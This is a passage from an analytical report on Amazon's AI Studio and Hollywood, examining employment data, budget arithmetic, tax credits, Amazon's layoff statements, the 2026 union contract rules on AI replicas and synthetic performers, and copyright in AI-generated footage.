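With three series, the studio could truthfully announce 50% more hires while providing 25% less work. If the same 200 people shared that work, each would have 15 paid weeks instead of 20, spread over more jobs with gaps between them. Faster turnover would let a crew start its next show earlier only if someone had ordered that show.

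Cheng estimates that a show could be made for between half and almost a fifth of its old budget, so the same money would pay for two to five times as many shows. The studio in this example would then provide between half the old amount of work and a quarter more than before. The extra shows would also need viewers. The number of American streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022 and fell back to 414 in 2025, according to a Los Angeles County study reported in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). If every streaming company halved its crews and schedules, each series would provide a quarter of the work, and the companies would together have to make 1,656 series a year to keep the amount of work at its 2025 level. That is about three times as many as at the height of the boom, when several of the companies were losing money.

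*Moses* also shows why the length of each job matters. Erwin says it employed 600 people, which would amount to 600 paid weeks if each worked for one week, or 6,000 if each worked for ten.

### How much of the budget reaches workers

A second calculation leaves out crews and schedules altogether. With a fixed budget, the number of shows is the budget divided by the cost of a show. The pay on each show is its cost multiplied by labour's share of that cost. Multiply the two, and the cost of a show cancels out:

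total pay = budget × labour's share

If a studio's total budget stays the same, halving the cost of each show doesn't in itself change how much the studio pays people. Total pay changes only if labour's share of the budget changes. In Doug Shapiro's breakdown of big productions, that share is about two-thirds, or $67 million of a $100 million budget. If ten percentage points of the budget move from wages to computing and software, total pay falls 15% to $57 million, however many shows the studio makes.

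The money for AI doesn't have to come out of wages, though. A production that stays on a soundstage saves on flights, hotels, trucks and building materials. If those savings cover the computing and leave enough to pay for another week's work, labour's share goes up and Cheng is right. Crew size therefore isn't enough to settle Amazon's claim, and a breakdown of one AI-assisted budget into wages and other costs would be very useful.

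Even if total pay stays the same, it may go to different people. In the $100 million example, writers, producers, directors and leading actors receive $18 million, and everyone else receives $49 million. If the cost of a show halves, the same budget makes twice as many shows. If each show pays the first group as much as before, that group receives $36 million. With total pay unchanged at $67 million, everyone else receives $31 million, a fall of 37%. More shows would then mean more work for writers and actors in speaking parts, and considerably less for the people who build, light and finish the pictures.

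### Who would lose work and who would gain

Extras are among the workers most exposed to job losses, because they are usually paid by the day and a generated crowd directly replaces them. Filming a crowd of 300 for one day provides 300 days of paid work, but only 20 if the crew films 20 people, as on *Moses*, and AI adds the rest.

Set builders face a similar loss. In 1926, according to the Miami Herald, Cecil B. DeMille hired hundreds of workers to build a Jerusalem set for *The King of Kings* on the lot where Erwin filmed *Moses* a century later. Erwin still needed people to put up cardboard columns and build partial sets of sand and rock, but his production gave carpenters, plasterers and painters far less work.

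A shoot that stays in the studio also needs no location scouts and fewer drivers. Hotels and caterers near the location, which is Greece for *House of David*, lose business as well.

AI is likely to automate effects artists' simplest and most repetitive tasks first. One of these is rotoscoping, much of which American productions had already sent to India and other countries with lower wages, so many of the job losses will not appear in Californian statistics. AI could bring some outsourced work back, as Erwin argues, but one artist in Los Angeles with good software might replace many people in Mumbai.

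Animators have less protection than live-action crews because nearly all of their work is making images. People Matters, a human resources site, lists storyboarding, animation, clean-up and character rigging (building the skeleton used to move a figure) among the tasks that AI is taking over. Professionals described AI as replacing entire layers of production work, and some creators reported savings of up to 90% on animation projects. If spending on wages also fell by 90% per project, a studio would have to make ten projects instead of one to pay its artists the same total amount.

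AI could both create and take away work for voice actors. AI dubs compete with human casts on popular anime, but take no work from actors on obscure films that nobody would have paid to dub. Amazon has said that its AI-made animated series use human voice actors, so more of these series would mean more work for them.

The people most likely to gain are those who can direct the tools and judge the results: artists who know how a shot should look, editors who work on the stage during filming, and technicians who run LED walls. Across California's creative industries, Otis College (2026) found that total employment had fallen while the number of creative professionals had grown and wages had risen sharply. It describes an economy losing its support functions. Those industries extend well beyond film, and the figures don't isolate the effect of AI. But the pattern matches the 37% example, in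 that the total can look healthy while one group does much worse than another. New jobs also won't necessarily go to the people who lose old ones, since a 55-year-old set carpenter can't easily become a video-model specialist.

### Why Hollywood has lost jobs since 2022

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly employment in American film and video production, so readers can use the dates to check how much of the decline AI could have caused.

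| Month | Production jobs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak of the streaming boom |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors still on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Partial recovery |
| January 2025 | 196,600 | A month before *House of David* opened |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

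Production lost 103,900 jobs over the whole period, 92,500 of them (89%) by January 2025. At that point, *House of David* and *The Eternaut* had not come out, and video models could hardly keep a face consistent across two shots. The decline since then is hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation. Employment averaged 193,300 in 2025 and 192,700 in the first two months of 2026.

Los Angeles had the same early collapse in film and sound recording jobs. They averaged 149,900 in 2022, 109,800 in 2023, 109,600 in 2024 and 101,100 in 2025, according to *All Employees*, an official data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. About 82% of the loss came in 2023, the year of the strikes, and the jobs had not returned by 2025.

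The Ankler describes the county's loss of 41,000 jobs over three years as "subtraction by machine", but the timing counts against AI as the main explanation. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a larger figure with the same problem, from an analysis that found 200,000 fewer American creative and media jobs since the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, a month after film production employment peaked. Any count that starts then includes jobs lost because of the end of the streaming boom and two strikes, as well as any lost to AI, unless the analyst finds a way to separate them.

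Production moving elsewhere explains much of the rest. Los Angeles had been losing market share for decades, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Economic Opportunity's *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry In Los Angeles* (2025). The county study of November 2026 attributes more than three-quarters of the fall in the county's cinema film production since 2019 to lost share. The county's share of streaming series dropped from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. Applied to the national totals, those shares give roughly 90 series in 2019 and 98 in 2025. At its 2019 share, the county would have had 143 series in 2025.

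Work has also left the country. Several Hollywood unions commissioned a study that counted the cast and crew on the major American studios' productions. The share working on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%, and the equivalent share for television fell from 86% to 58%, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026). The unions have an interest in the subject, but foreign tax rebates and lower wages were drawing productions abroad long before AI could generate crowd scenes.

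AI may have contributed more to the most recent job losses. People Matters cites state data showing that film and sound recording in Los Angeles County lost another 6,700 jobs in the year to May 2026, about 7% of the 2025 average. *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026) reported a further drop nationally. By then studios were using AI tools on hundreds of titles. However, the monthly figures don't count animators or effects artists separately, so the total could stay fairly stable even if employment in those trades fell steeply. Studios may also postpone projects because they expect effects to be cheaper next year, and employment tables wouldn't show that reason.

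The job totals probably understate how badly workers have done. Employment in the county's film and sound recording industry fell about 30% between 2022 and late 2024, from 142,000 to 100,000, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also cites a Wall Street Journal finding that people behind the camera had worked 36% fewer hours since 2022. The two figures may cover different groups, but they suggest that many people who still work in the industry are getting less work. A boom in short AI-assisted productions could widen the gap between the number of jobs and the hours worked.

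### Bringing the work back to California

Cheng proposes that California help Los Angeles in particular by extending the state's production incentives to AI-assisted work. He told Masunaga that a production that relies on AI needs a soundstage and has no reason to go to London, and that California has both the technology companies and the experienced crews. Amazon had spoken to "a number of bodies" about the idea by June 2026, but Cheng didn't yet know who would take it forward.

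*Moses* supports his argument, since its crew never left Los Angeles. *House of David* supports it less, since its second season used an LED wall in Los Angeles but its third is filming in Greece. The same software runs just as well on a rented stage in London, so AI removes one reason to travel, but foreign rebates still attract productions. If the work does come back to Los Angeles, the jobs will come from another city.

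California enlarged its film and television tax credit in 2025. Shooting days in Los Angeles still fell by 16.1% that year, to 19,694, though the last quarter was slightly better than the one before, according to *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* by FilmLA, the local permit office. FilmLA predicted that the full effect of the new credit would come later, but the recovery has been partial at best. By July 2026 the state had awarded credits to 170 projects, according to FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026), but shooting days in the second quarter were 12.7% lower than a year earlier. They fell again in the third quarter, by 4.8% to 4,171, according to *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026). Subsidised productions made up 40% of scripted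 location shooting, double the share of a year before, and kept film and television roughly level, so the quarter would presumably have been worse without the credit. A year after the expansion, workers interviewed for *President Trump says ‘Hollywood is dead.’* (Bushman, 2026) called the business "dying" and "incredibly uncertain".

These counts will become a less reliable measure of employment if Cheng's plans succeed. FilmLA's permits cover location shooting, so a series that moves from the street to a soundstage is no longer counted, even if it employs just as many people.

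Whether an AI incentive paid for jobs would depend on its design. A film tax credit refunds part of what a production spends in the state. Suppose a show spends $3 million on local crew wages and $1 million on computing, and the credit is 30%. If only wages count, the state pays $900,000. If computing counts too, the state pays $1.2 million, and the extra $300,000 rewards spending that may go to a data centre in another state. The studio would also keep the same credit if it moved money from wages to computing. A credit tied to paid hours in California would fit Cheng's argument better, because it would reward Amazon for what he predicts.

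A bill awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision in September 2026 also offered a tax credit that could benefit editors, sound designers and other post-production workers, according to Guzman-Lopez (2026), in *Hollywood editors are hurting. Can a new tax credit change things?*. These trades are among those where AI is spreading fastest, so the same question about wages and software applies to them.

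### Amazon's own layoffs

Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds while it was setting up AI Studio, and has given several accounts of AI's part in the cuts. In an October 2025 memo telling staff that it would eliminate about 14,000 roles, Amazon (2025) called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said the company needed to be "organized more leanly" to keep up. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* reported that a few days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and that the reason was culture. By this he meant the layers of management that had built up during years of fast growth. A spokesperson said AI was not behind "the vast majority" of the cuts, according to a news report copied in techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*, which leaves open whether AI was behind the rest.

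The second round, in January 2026, removed about 16,000 roles. This time Amazon (2026) cited layers and bureaucracy, not AI, in its message to employees. Prime Video staff were among those laid off, according to ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI*, which adds that Amazon had also blamed overhiring during the pandemic. Yet the Reuters report in which Cheng presented AI Studio, republished by Interaksyon a week later, said Amazon had cited its successes with AI as one reason for the 30,000 cuts. It mentioned "a number of" losses at Prime Video but gave no figure.

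The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amazon's latest quarterly profit had risen nearly 40% to about $21 billion, and that the company expected generative AI to replace some corporate workers over the next few years. The various statements are easier to reconcile if people can lose their jobs because of AI even when it doesn't take over their work. In the October memo, Amazon also described "shifting resources" to its biggest bets. A firm that spends heavily on data centres may want a smaller payroll even if no program has replaced anyone. Money would then move from wages to computing, as in the budget calculation.

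In January Amazon told staff that it did not plan to announce broad cuts every few months. A much smaller round in early December 2026 affected fewer than 1,000 people in Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources, according to *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026). *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reports that the company again denied that AI was the cause.

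Amazon's explanations have varied so much that Hollywood workers have a reason to be wary of its assurances about AI and jobs. But none of this is direct evidence about film crews, who work for individual productions rather than on Amazon's corporate staff.

### What Amazon spends on cast and crew

Amazon can answer that it has been spending more on films. It says it invested more in cast and crew for its 2026 films than Amazon and MGM spent on all their films from 2017 to 2020. In that comparison, Amazon counts the whole production cost as money paid to the people who make a film, from actors to carpenters and boom operators.

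But a production budget also pays for stages, cameras, travel, timber and software. Amazon's films from 2022 to 2026 cost $5.22 billion, of which about $3.5 billion went to labour if its share was two-thirds, as in Shapiro's breakdown. Total pay could still have doubled along with spending if labour's share stayed the same, though a few expensive stars could account for a good part of the increase. The figures cover films made anywhere in the world, leave out series, and don't count the people employed or the weeks they worked.

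Amazon's definition would also hide a shift in spending from workers to computing, the change that matters most for jobs. If Amazon spent $10 million less on carpenters and effects artists for a future film and $10 million more on computing, the production cost would stay the same, and Amazon could report an unchanged investment in cast and crew.

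## What do union contracts allow Amazon to do with AI?

Hollywood's union contracts let Amazon do most of what AI Studio was set up to do, including generating scenery and cartoon characters. Their strictest rules cover copying a real actor, which usually requires the actor's consent and often extra pay. They also restrict using invented, human-looking performers in roles that people could play. They place almost no limits on Amazon training its own models on its own films.

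### Who bargains with whom

The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates union contracts for the major studios and streaming companies as a group. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents writers, SAG-AFTRA represents actors and extras, and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors and their assistants. Most crew members belong to IATSE, while the Teamsters represent drivers and location managers. The Animation Guild is a branch of IATSE.

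The alliance signed the writers' 2026 contract on behalf of about 300 named companies, including Amazon Studios LLC, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Pictures and MGM Television Entertainment (WGA, 2026). The contracts set minimum terms, so a star can still negotiate stricter limits on AI.

| Union | Latest approval by members | Contract runs |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 24 April 2026, 90.4% in favour | 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 |
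| SAG-AFTRA | 4 June 2026, 91.4% in favour | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 |
| DGA | 25 June 2026, "overwhelmingly" | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 |
| IATSE and Teamsters (Hollywood crews) | Summer 2024 | 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2027 |
| Animation Guild | December 2024 | 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2027 |

The writers cast 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). Only 19.25% of eligible actors voted, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported, so about 18% of those eligible voted for the deal. The directors' leaders, Nolan and Hollander (2026), gave no figures when they announced the result in *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin*. The same ballots also covered pay, pensions and health insurance, so the results can't show what members thought of the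 AI terms.

### The rules from 2023

AI was a central issue in 2023, when the writers and actors went on strike. The directors reached a deal without striking. In it, both sides confirmed that AI is not a person and cannot replace the duties of Directors Guild of America members, according to Hey SoCal's *Directors Guild members ratify 3-year agreement with producers* (2023).

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won a rule that software can't count as a writer. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated outline, it has to disclose that AI generated it, and it can't use the outline to reduce the writer's credit or pay the lower fee for a rewrite. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it. The WGA also reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is prohibited. Under these rules, an agent in Project Nara could read a finished script and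 list its shots, but Amazon couldn't credit it with writing a scene.

The actors were most worried about digital replicas, computer-made likenesses of a real performer's voice or appearance. The studios had wanted to scan extras, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose, including AI training, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. The studios described their offer differently during the talks. In its *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers*, AMPTP promised specific consent in advance and said that later uses of an extra's replica would also need consent. The two accounts may describe different stages of the negotiations.

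The actors ratified the final contract in December 2023 with 78% in favour. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that a producer owns the material it makes from an actor's work, but can't use a replica without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. The same applies to voices. Extras have similar protection, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024), and a general permission to use their "simulated likeness" does not override it.

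SAG-AFTRA acknowledges in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica, which limits the protection that consent offers. An extra who needs a day's wages is in a much weaker position to refuse than a star, who can say no and keep the part.

### What changed in 2026

The writers gained little on AI. They kept their 2023 protections and the right to meet each company at least twice a year about its use of the technology. The main addition concerns scripts used for training. A company must now notify the guild when it licenses scripts to train an AI system, but only if all these conditions hold:

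- The company grants the licence to a business outside its own corporate group.
- The company receives compensation for it.
- The AI system is commercially available to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

The guild can then ask to meet about the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The new requirements also cover the films and series based on the scripts, according to the simpler summary by WGA (2026). But the studios refused to promise any payment, a key demand, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

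Actors and directors got similar notice rules. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reports that the studios agreed to "bargain" over any compensation due to directors and describes this term as consistent with the other two deals. The writers' agreement guarantees only a discussion, which a studio can hold without offering any money.

The actors made more progress on replicas. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes, including these:

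- A replica made from ordinary footage now has the same protection as one made from a scan. Producers no longer need to put an actor in a scanning booth to make a convincing copy.
- If a producer uses a replica that it didn't make itself, such as one the actor already had, it must pay at least the daily minimum for an actor. It also owes residuals, the payments for reuse, wherever a live performance would have earned them.
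- Producers will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. This applies only to productions that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027.
- Producers can't use a replica during a strike if it would require consent and the actor could refuse to work.
- A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for its use unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules.
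- Producers need a business reason for asking to scan someone, but they don't automatically have to disclose it.

The dubbing rule would not have stopped Prime Video's AI dubs of anime if the synthetic voices did not imitate any particular person. Those shows also came from Japanese companies that had no reason to sign an American actors' contract.

The directors' union, the DGA, focused on who controls generated images. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), the DGA's guide for television directors, summarizes the new rule as "footage is footage." If an AI artist generates waves for the Red Sea, the director has the same authority over them as over waves that a crew films. The studios will also pay for AI training for DGA members. The union renewed the 2023 requirement that a person do its members' work (DGA, 2026). These rules protect a director's authority better than an assistant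 director's income, because a shorter shoot still means less work.

### Tilly Norwood and the invented actor

In September 2025 the Dutch actor and producer Eline Van der Velden promoted Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated young woman, as an actress and said that talent agents were interested. Many actors were furious. SAG-AFTRA objected that Tilly was a computer-generated character, built with software trained on real performers' work without their permission.

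A digital replica needs the consent of the person it copies, but a synthetic performer like Tilly isn't a copy of any one person, so there is nobody to ask. The 2023 contract already required producers to notify the union and bargain before using one. The union was expected to go further in 2026 with the "Tilly Tax", under which a production using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human actor would have earned.

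The studios rejected the idea of such a payment. Two studio sources told TheWrap, for its article *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that it was out of the question while the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Instead, the two sides agreed on a principle "strongly favoring human performances." Producers said they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film or series. The value has to be significant compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. For example, if a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why the producer doesn't use a digital replica of a paid actor.

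Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Albert Cheng's main argument for AI is that it saves money, but a cheaper performer doesn't obviously add value to the finished film. A producer could reply that the savings paid for better scenes elsewhere. If the union disagrees, an arbitrator will decide, and can award more in damages than a human actor would have earned.

Whether this deters studios as much as the tax depends on how often the union would win and how much it would get. Suppose an actor would have earned $50,000 for a part. The tax would always have cost the studio $50,000. If the studio expects to lose one arbitration in four, the average award would have to be $200,000 to cost it as much on average. The delay might matter more, since Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, four times as long as the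 shoot for *Moses*.

The definition of a synthetic performer covers only characters who seem to be real human performers, match no identifiable person and are not voiced by a human. A lifelike generated woman who speaks with a hired actor's voice seems to fall outside the rule, even though nobody has been paid to play her on screen. An American studio that combined generated images with human voices, as the makers of *Castle Walls* say they did, might avoid the restriction.

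### Crews and animators

The crews' 2024 contracts let employers require workers to use AI. IATSE members who use it in their jobs keep their union terms, and an employer can't make them write prompts in a way that displaces another worker under the contract. This would protect an editor whose boss wanted her to automate her assistant's job, but not a carpenter if a director chose an AI-generated palace before anyone had hired a construction crew.

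The Animation Guild's contract provides for notice and consultation about generative AI, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of jobs or give artists a general right to refuse to use the tools. Some members of the guild's negotiating committee publicly opposed the deal because they thought its AI terms were too weak. Many visual effects artists have less protection because they work for outside companies with no union contract.

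### Were Moses and the animated series union productions?

It is unclear which union agreements, if any, covered *Moses* and the series from the GenAI Creators' Fund. Amazon's membership of the alliance doesn't show which ones applied, because the company that employs the workers has to sign, and it signs with each union separately.

*Moses* was probably made under an actors' union contract. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for producers that haven't signed with it, and Ben Kingsley and O-T Fagbenle, as well-known screen actors, are likely to be members. The crew was likely unionized too, but this is only an inference from the shoot taking place on Amazon's own lot.

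Less is known about whether union contracts cover the animated series. Amazon said they would have human voice actors but didn't mention a contract. BuzzFeed, pocket.watch and Wonder Project, which made *Moses*, are missing from the list of companies in the writers' agreement. That is weak evidence that they haven't signed it, because studios often sign through subsidiaries with unrelated names. Netflix's name is missing too, although the WGA lists Netflix among the companies that pay residuals.

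Actors and writers may also get weaker terms on short, cheap programmes. The Association of Talent Agents notes that streaming programmes below the "high budget" category have negotiable rates and lack some of the usual conditions for actors. In the writers' contract, the residuals table for high-budget streaming starts at a programme length of 20 minutes, while The Bible Artist lists the first episode of *Moses* at 18 minutes. If AI cuts budgets as much as Cheng hopes, more series could fall below the high-budget category even if they look as expensive on screen.

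The crew filmed *Moses* in March 2026 and the animators finished their pilots by May, before the actors' new contract took effect in July. Any actors' agreement on these productions would therefore have started under the 2023 rules.

### Four things Amazon might want to do

The effect of the contracts is easiest to see in specific cases, assuming that the production has signed with the relevant unions.

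The rules for filling a crowd with generated extras depend on how the artists make the crowd. If they turn filmed extras into recognisable digital copies and use the copies in new ways, they need the extras' consent and will usually have to pay more. The producer also can't count the copies towards the number of extras it has to hire on union terms. If the software invents the people, there is nobody to ask for consent, and the contract doesn't settle which rules apply. The union could argue that the invented people are synthetic performers in human roles. A producer could answer that a blurred figure at the back of a battle has no role and doesn't give a clear impression of being a real actor.

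This gives productions an awkward incentive to invent crowds rather than copy real extras, because they have to deal with the extras' rights but may have no obligations to anyone for an invented crowd.

Under the 2023 rules, a producer can digitally alter a performance, including by making the actor look younger, without new consent as long as the result doesn't go beyond how it was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2026 contract specifies that the actor must have received the script by the last day of filming the scene, so a producer can't rewrite it afterwards to justify the change. If Kingsley's script described Moses as a young prince and he played him that way, the production probably needed no further permission. Generating a new scene that he never performed would require his consent and normally payment. A younger actor who might have got the part has no claim in either case.

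**Generating a cartoon character voiced by a human.** The actors' contracts allow this. The talking cupcake in *Cupcake & Friends* doesn't look like a human performer and has a human voice, so it isn't a synthetic performer. The voice actor still has rights, including additional ones under SAG-AFTRA's separate television animation agreements. The producer would need the actor's consent to clone the voice and add lines without another recording session. The animators are covered by the Animation Guild's contract only if their employer has signed it, and even then the contract doesn't stop the employer from generating the pictures.

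The contracts don't clearly ban Amazon from training a model on the MGM library, and they set no fixed payment for it. Under the new notice rule, Amazon would have to notify the unions and discuss the licence if it licensed the films to an independent AI company to train a public video generator. The rule doesn't apply if Amazon trains its own models for Project Nara, because no outside company receives a licence and the platform isn't open to the public. It probably wouldn't apply even if Amazon used the films to train a video model for public sale through Amazon Web Services, since the studio and Amazon Web Services belong to the same group.

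Writers still have some room to challenge Amazon's in-house AI training. The guild's reservation from 2023 remains in place, and the new contract preserves its right under labour law to request information it needs to enforce the AI rules. The guild could ask Amazon which scripts or films it used for training, but it would then have to show that Amazon owed money for that use.

The strongest argument for payment is the analogy with residuals. Writers and actors earn more when a studio shows a film again, so they can reasonably ask for a share when it uses the film to build a valuable product. The analogy is imperfect because a rerun shows an identifiable work, while a model may learn a little from thousands of films, so it would be hard to calculate how much one screenplay contributed. That difficulty favours a simple formula, such as a fixed share of licence income. Studios already pay residuals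 by formula, without measuring exactly how much each writer contributed to a film's success.

### Protection or flexibility?

Some SAG-AFTRA members have warned that studios will face little constraint in using AI performers, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union can bargain and go to arbitration, but it can't strike over synthetic performers until 2030 because the contract lasts four years, one more than usual. Video models are improving quickly (in 2023, they could barely produce a few seconds of convincing movement), so limiting the union's strongest bargaining tool for four years is a serious concession.

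The studios argue that fast progress is a reason to keep the rules flexible, since a detailed rule written in 2026 might regulate software that nobody uses by 2028. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer whom TheWrap interviewed, thinks the duty to negotiate "opens the door to continued discussion in real time on real projects". Those cases could guide the next contract. Crabtree-Ireland adds that a studio can't know how an arbitrator will interpret the value test, and he considers that uncertainty "a deterrent".

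He is probably right about leading roles. A studio that cast a synthetic performer like Tilly Norwood in a major film would face bad publicity, a delay and possibly large damages, to save one salary. The deterrent is weaker for small parts and background figures, where the savings add up over many productions and it isn't clear that the rule applies.

A stricter contract would also bind only the companies that signed it. Prime Video could still buy a series like *Castle Walls* from a producer in Istanbul, and a ban in Hollywood might make such purchases more attractive. This supports the studios' case for flexibility, but it also means the unions can't protect their members' jobs through these contracts alone.

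The 2026 agreements do the most for people whose faces, voices or names have value, and much less for set builders, effects artists and extras. Crews and animators will negotiate next, before their contracts expire in July 2027. In *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, the law firm Jackson Lewis expects AI to remain a central issue in future bargaining.

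## Can Amazon own AI-made footage and keep its films out of other models?

Amazon can probably own an AI-assisted series as a whole, but not every picture in it. It can keep unreleased footage out of other companies' models much more easily than films that anyone can watch. In February 2026, Albert Cheng called protecting intellectual property and keeping AI-made content out of other models essential to AI Studio, Interaksyon reported. If a generated picture has no copyright, nobody needs Amazon's permission to train a model on it, so only secrecy and contracts can protect it.

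### Why copyright needs a human author

In the United States, copyright begins automatically when a person creates an original work and records it. A studio can own that copyright, but a human has to create the work. Many AI companies tell customers that they own whatever the software generates. This keeps the AI company from claiming the output, but the company has no copyright to transfer if no human created the work.

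Stephen Thaler tested the rule with a picture he said his AI system had made by itself. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and he lost in court. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026* (2026). Thaler had conceded that no person contributed anything creative, so the case gives little guidance on a production in which artists make hundreds of choices.

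The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) is more useful, though courts can disagree with it. The Office concluded that using AI to assist an artist doesn't reduce copyright protection and that purely generated material has none. For cases in between, protection depends on how much a person controlled the particular images, words or sounds, rather than the idea behind them. The Office also concluded that, with current technology, a prompt alone doesn't give enough control.

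The Copyright Office compared prompting to commissioning a sculpture, where a customer who gives the artist detailed directions doesn't become an author. It also tried a long prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The output matched only some of the instructions, and the generator filled in details that the prompt had left open, including a human hand and clothes under the robe, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

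The Copyright Office's view is that trying hundreds of prompts doesn't strengthen a claim to copyright, because copyright depends on originality, not effort. The Authors Guild compared the process to spinning a roulette wheel until a good result comes up. Several law professors told the Office that a person who writes a sufficiently detailed prompt should count as the author of the output. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the big studios' trade group, warned against a permanent rule because prompts might become much more detailed.

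The way video models work supports the Office's position for now. The same prompt produces a different fisherwoman on each run, so the prompt can't have determined her face. But this argument weakens as artists control more of the picture, and the Office accepts that future systems might allow enough control.

Jason Allen is testing this question in federal court. He used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with Midjourney, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The firm says neither the courts nor the Copyright Office has drawn a clear line. Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result. The comparison is strong because the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a portrait photographer was an author, but that photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and draperies himself.

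According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, the government replies that Midjourney made the expressive choices and that Allen could have registered his later work in Photoshop if he had disclaimed the generated parts. Both sides finished their written arguments in early 2026, and no ruling was publicly known by early December.

### From a single prompt to a whole series

Applied to productions like Amazon's, the Office's approach would probably give these results:

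| Footage | What Amazon could own | What others could copy |
|---|---|---|
| A shot made from a typed prompt | The text of the prompt, if it is creative enough | The whole picture |
| A generated shot that an artist partly repaints | The creative changes | The parts the artist left alone |
| A filmed actor in front of a generated valley | The footage of the actor and the creative arrangement of the two | The valley by itself |
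| A whole series | The script, filmed performances, music, editing and arrangement of shots | Purely generated shots, without the sound |

An animator can strengthen the copyright claim to a generated shot by giving the model more than a text prompt. The Copyright Office protects a person's own work where it remains visible in the result. If an animator designs and poses the fisherwoman in Maya, and the video model adds only skin, cloth and light, much of what the audience sees is the animator's work. Project Nara's links to Maya and Storyboard Pro could therefore be useful legally as well as practically.

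For copyright, the kind of change an editor makes by hand to an AI-generated shot matters more than the hours spent on it. Repainting a boy's face so that he looks frightened is a creative decision, but removing his sixth finger may add nothing original, even though it is necessary.

A production has a stronger copyright claim when it films real actors. Commenters told the Copyright Office that artists had used de-ageing tools for years, and the Office agreed that assistive uses don't limit protection. Making Ben Kingsley look younger in *Moses* should therefore not weaken the copyright in his scenes. But the Office considers how people use a system, so it would treat the generation of a new performance differently.

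The closest precedent for a whole series is a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. In 2023 the Office registered its text and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual images made with Midjourney. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, with each registration covering only the human contribution. Under this approach, uploading a full episode of an AI-assisted series infringes Amazon's copyright, but copying four seconds of generated waves probably doesn't.

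Amazon would lose very little if it couldn't control the use of a few AI-made waves. A character is worth far more because a studio can sell toys and sequels based on it for decades. If an artist generated the fisherwoman's appearance from a prompt, a competitor could perhaps print her image on a shirt. Amazon would still own the scripts and recordings and might have a trademark in her name, but its claim to her appearance would be weaker.

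The simplest precaution is to have a person draw the character first, as Ay Yapım's artists did for *Castle Walls*. The cupcake in *Cupcake & Friends* also began as an illustrator's drawing, so its copyright should be fairly secure.

Gaps in ownership can also reduce the price of a series, because a foreign broadcaster normally wants an assurance that the seller owns everything in it. But the gaps are harder to exploit than the table suggests. A copier can't easily tell which parts of a finished shot a person made, and a wrong guess could lead to a lawsuit.

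### What a provenance record can prove

A good provenance record from Nara would show that an artist drew the fisherwoman on 3 March, that a named model animated the drawing on 10 March, and that another artist repainted her hands the next day.

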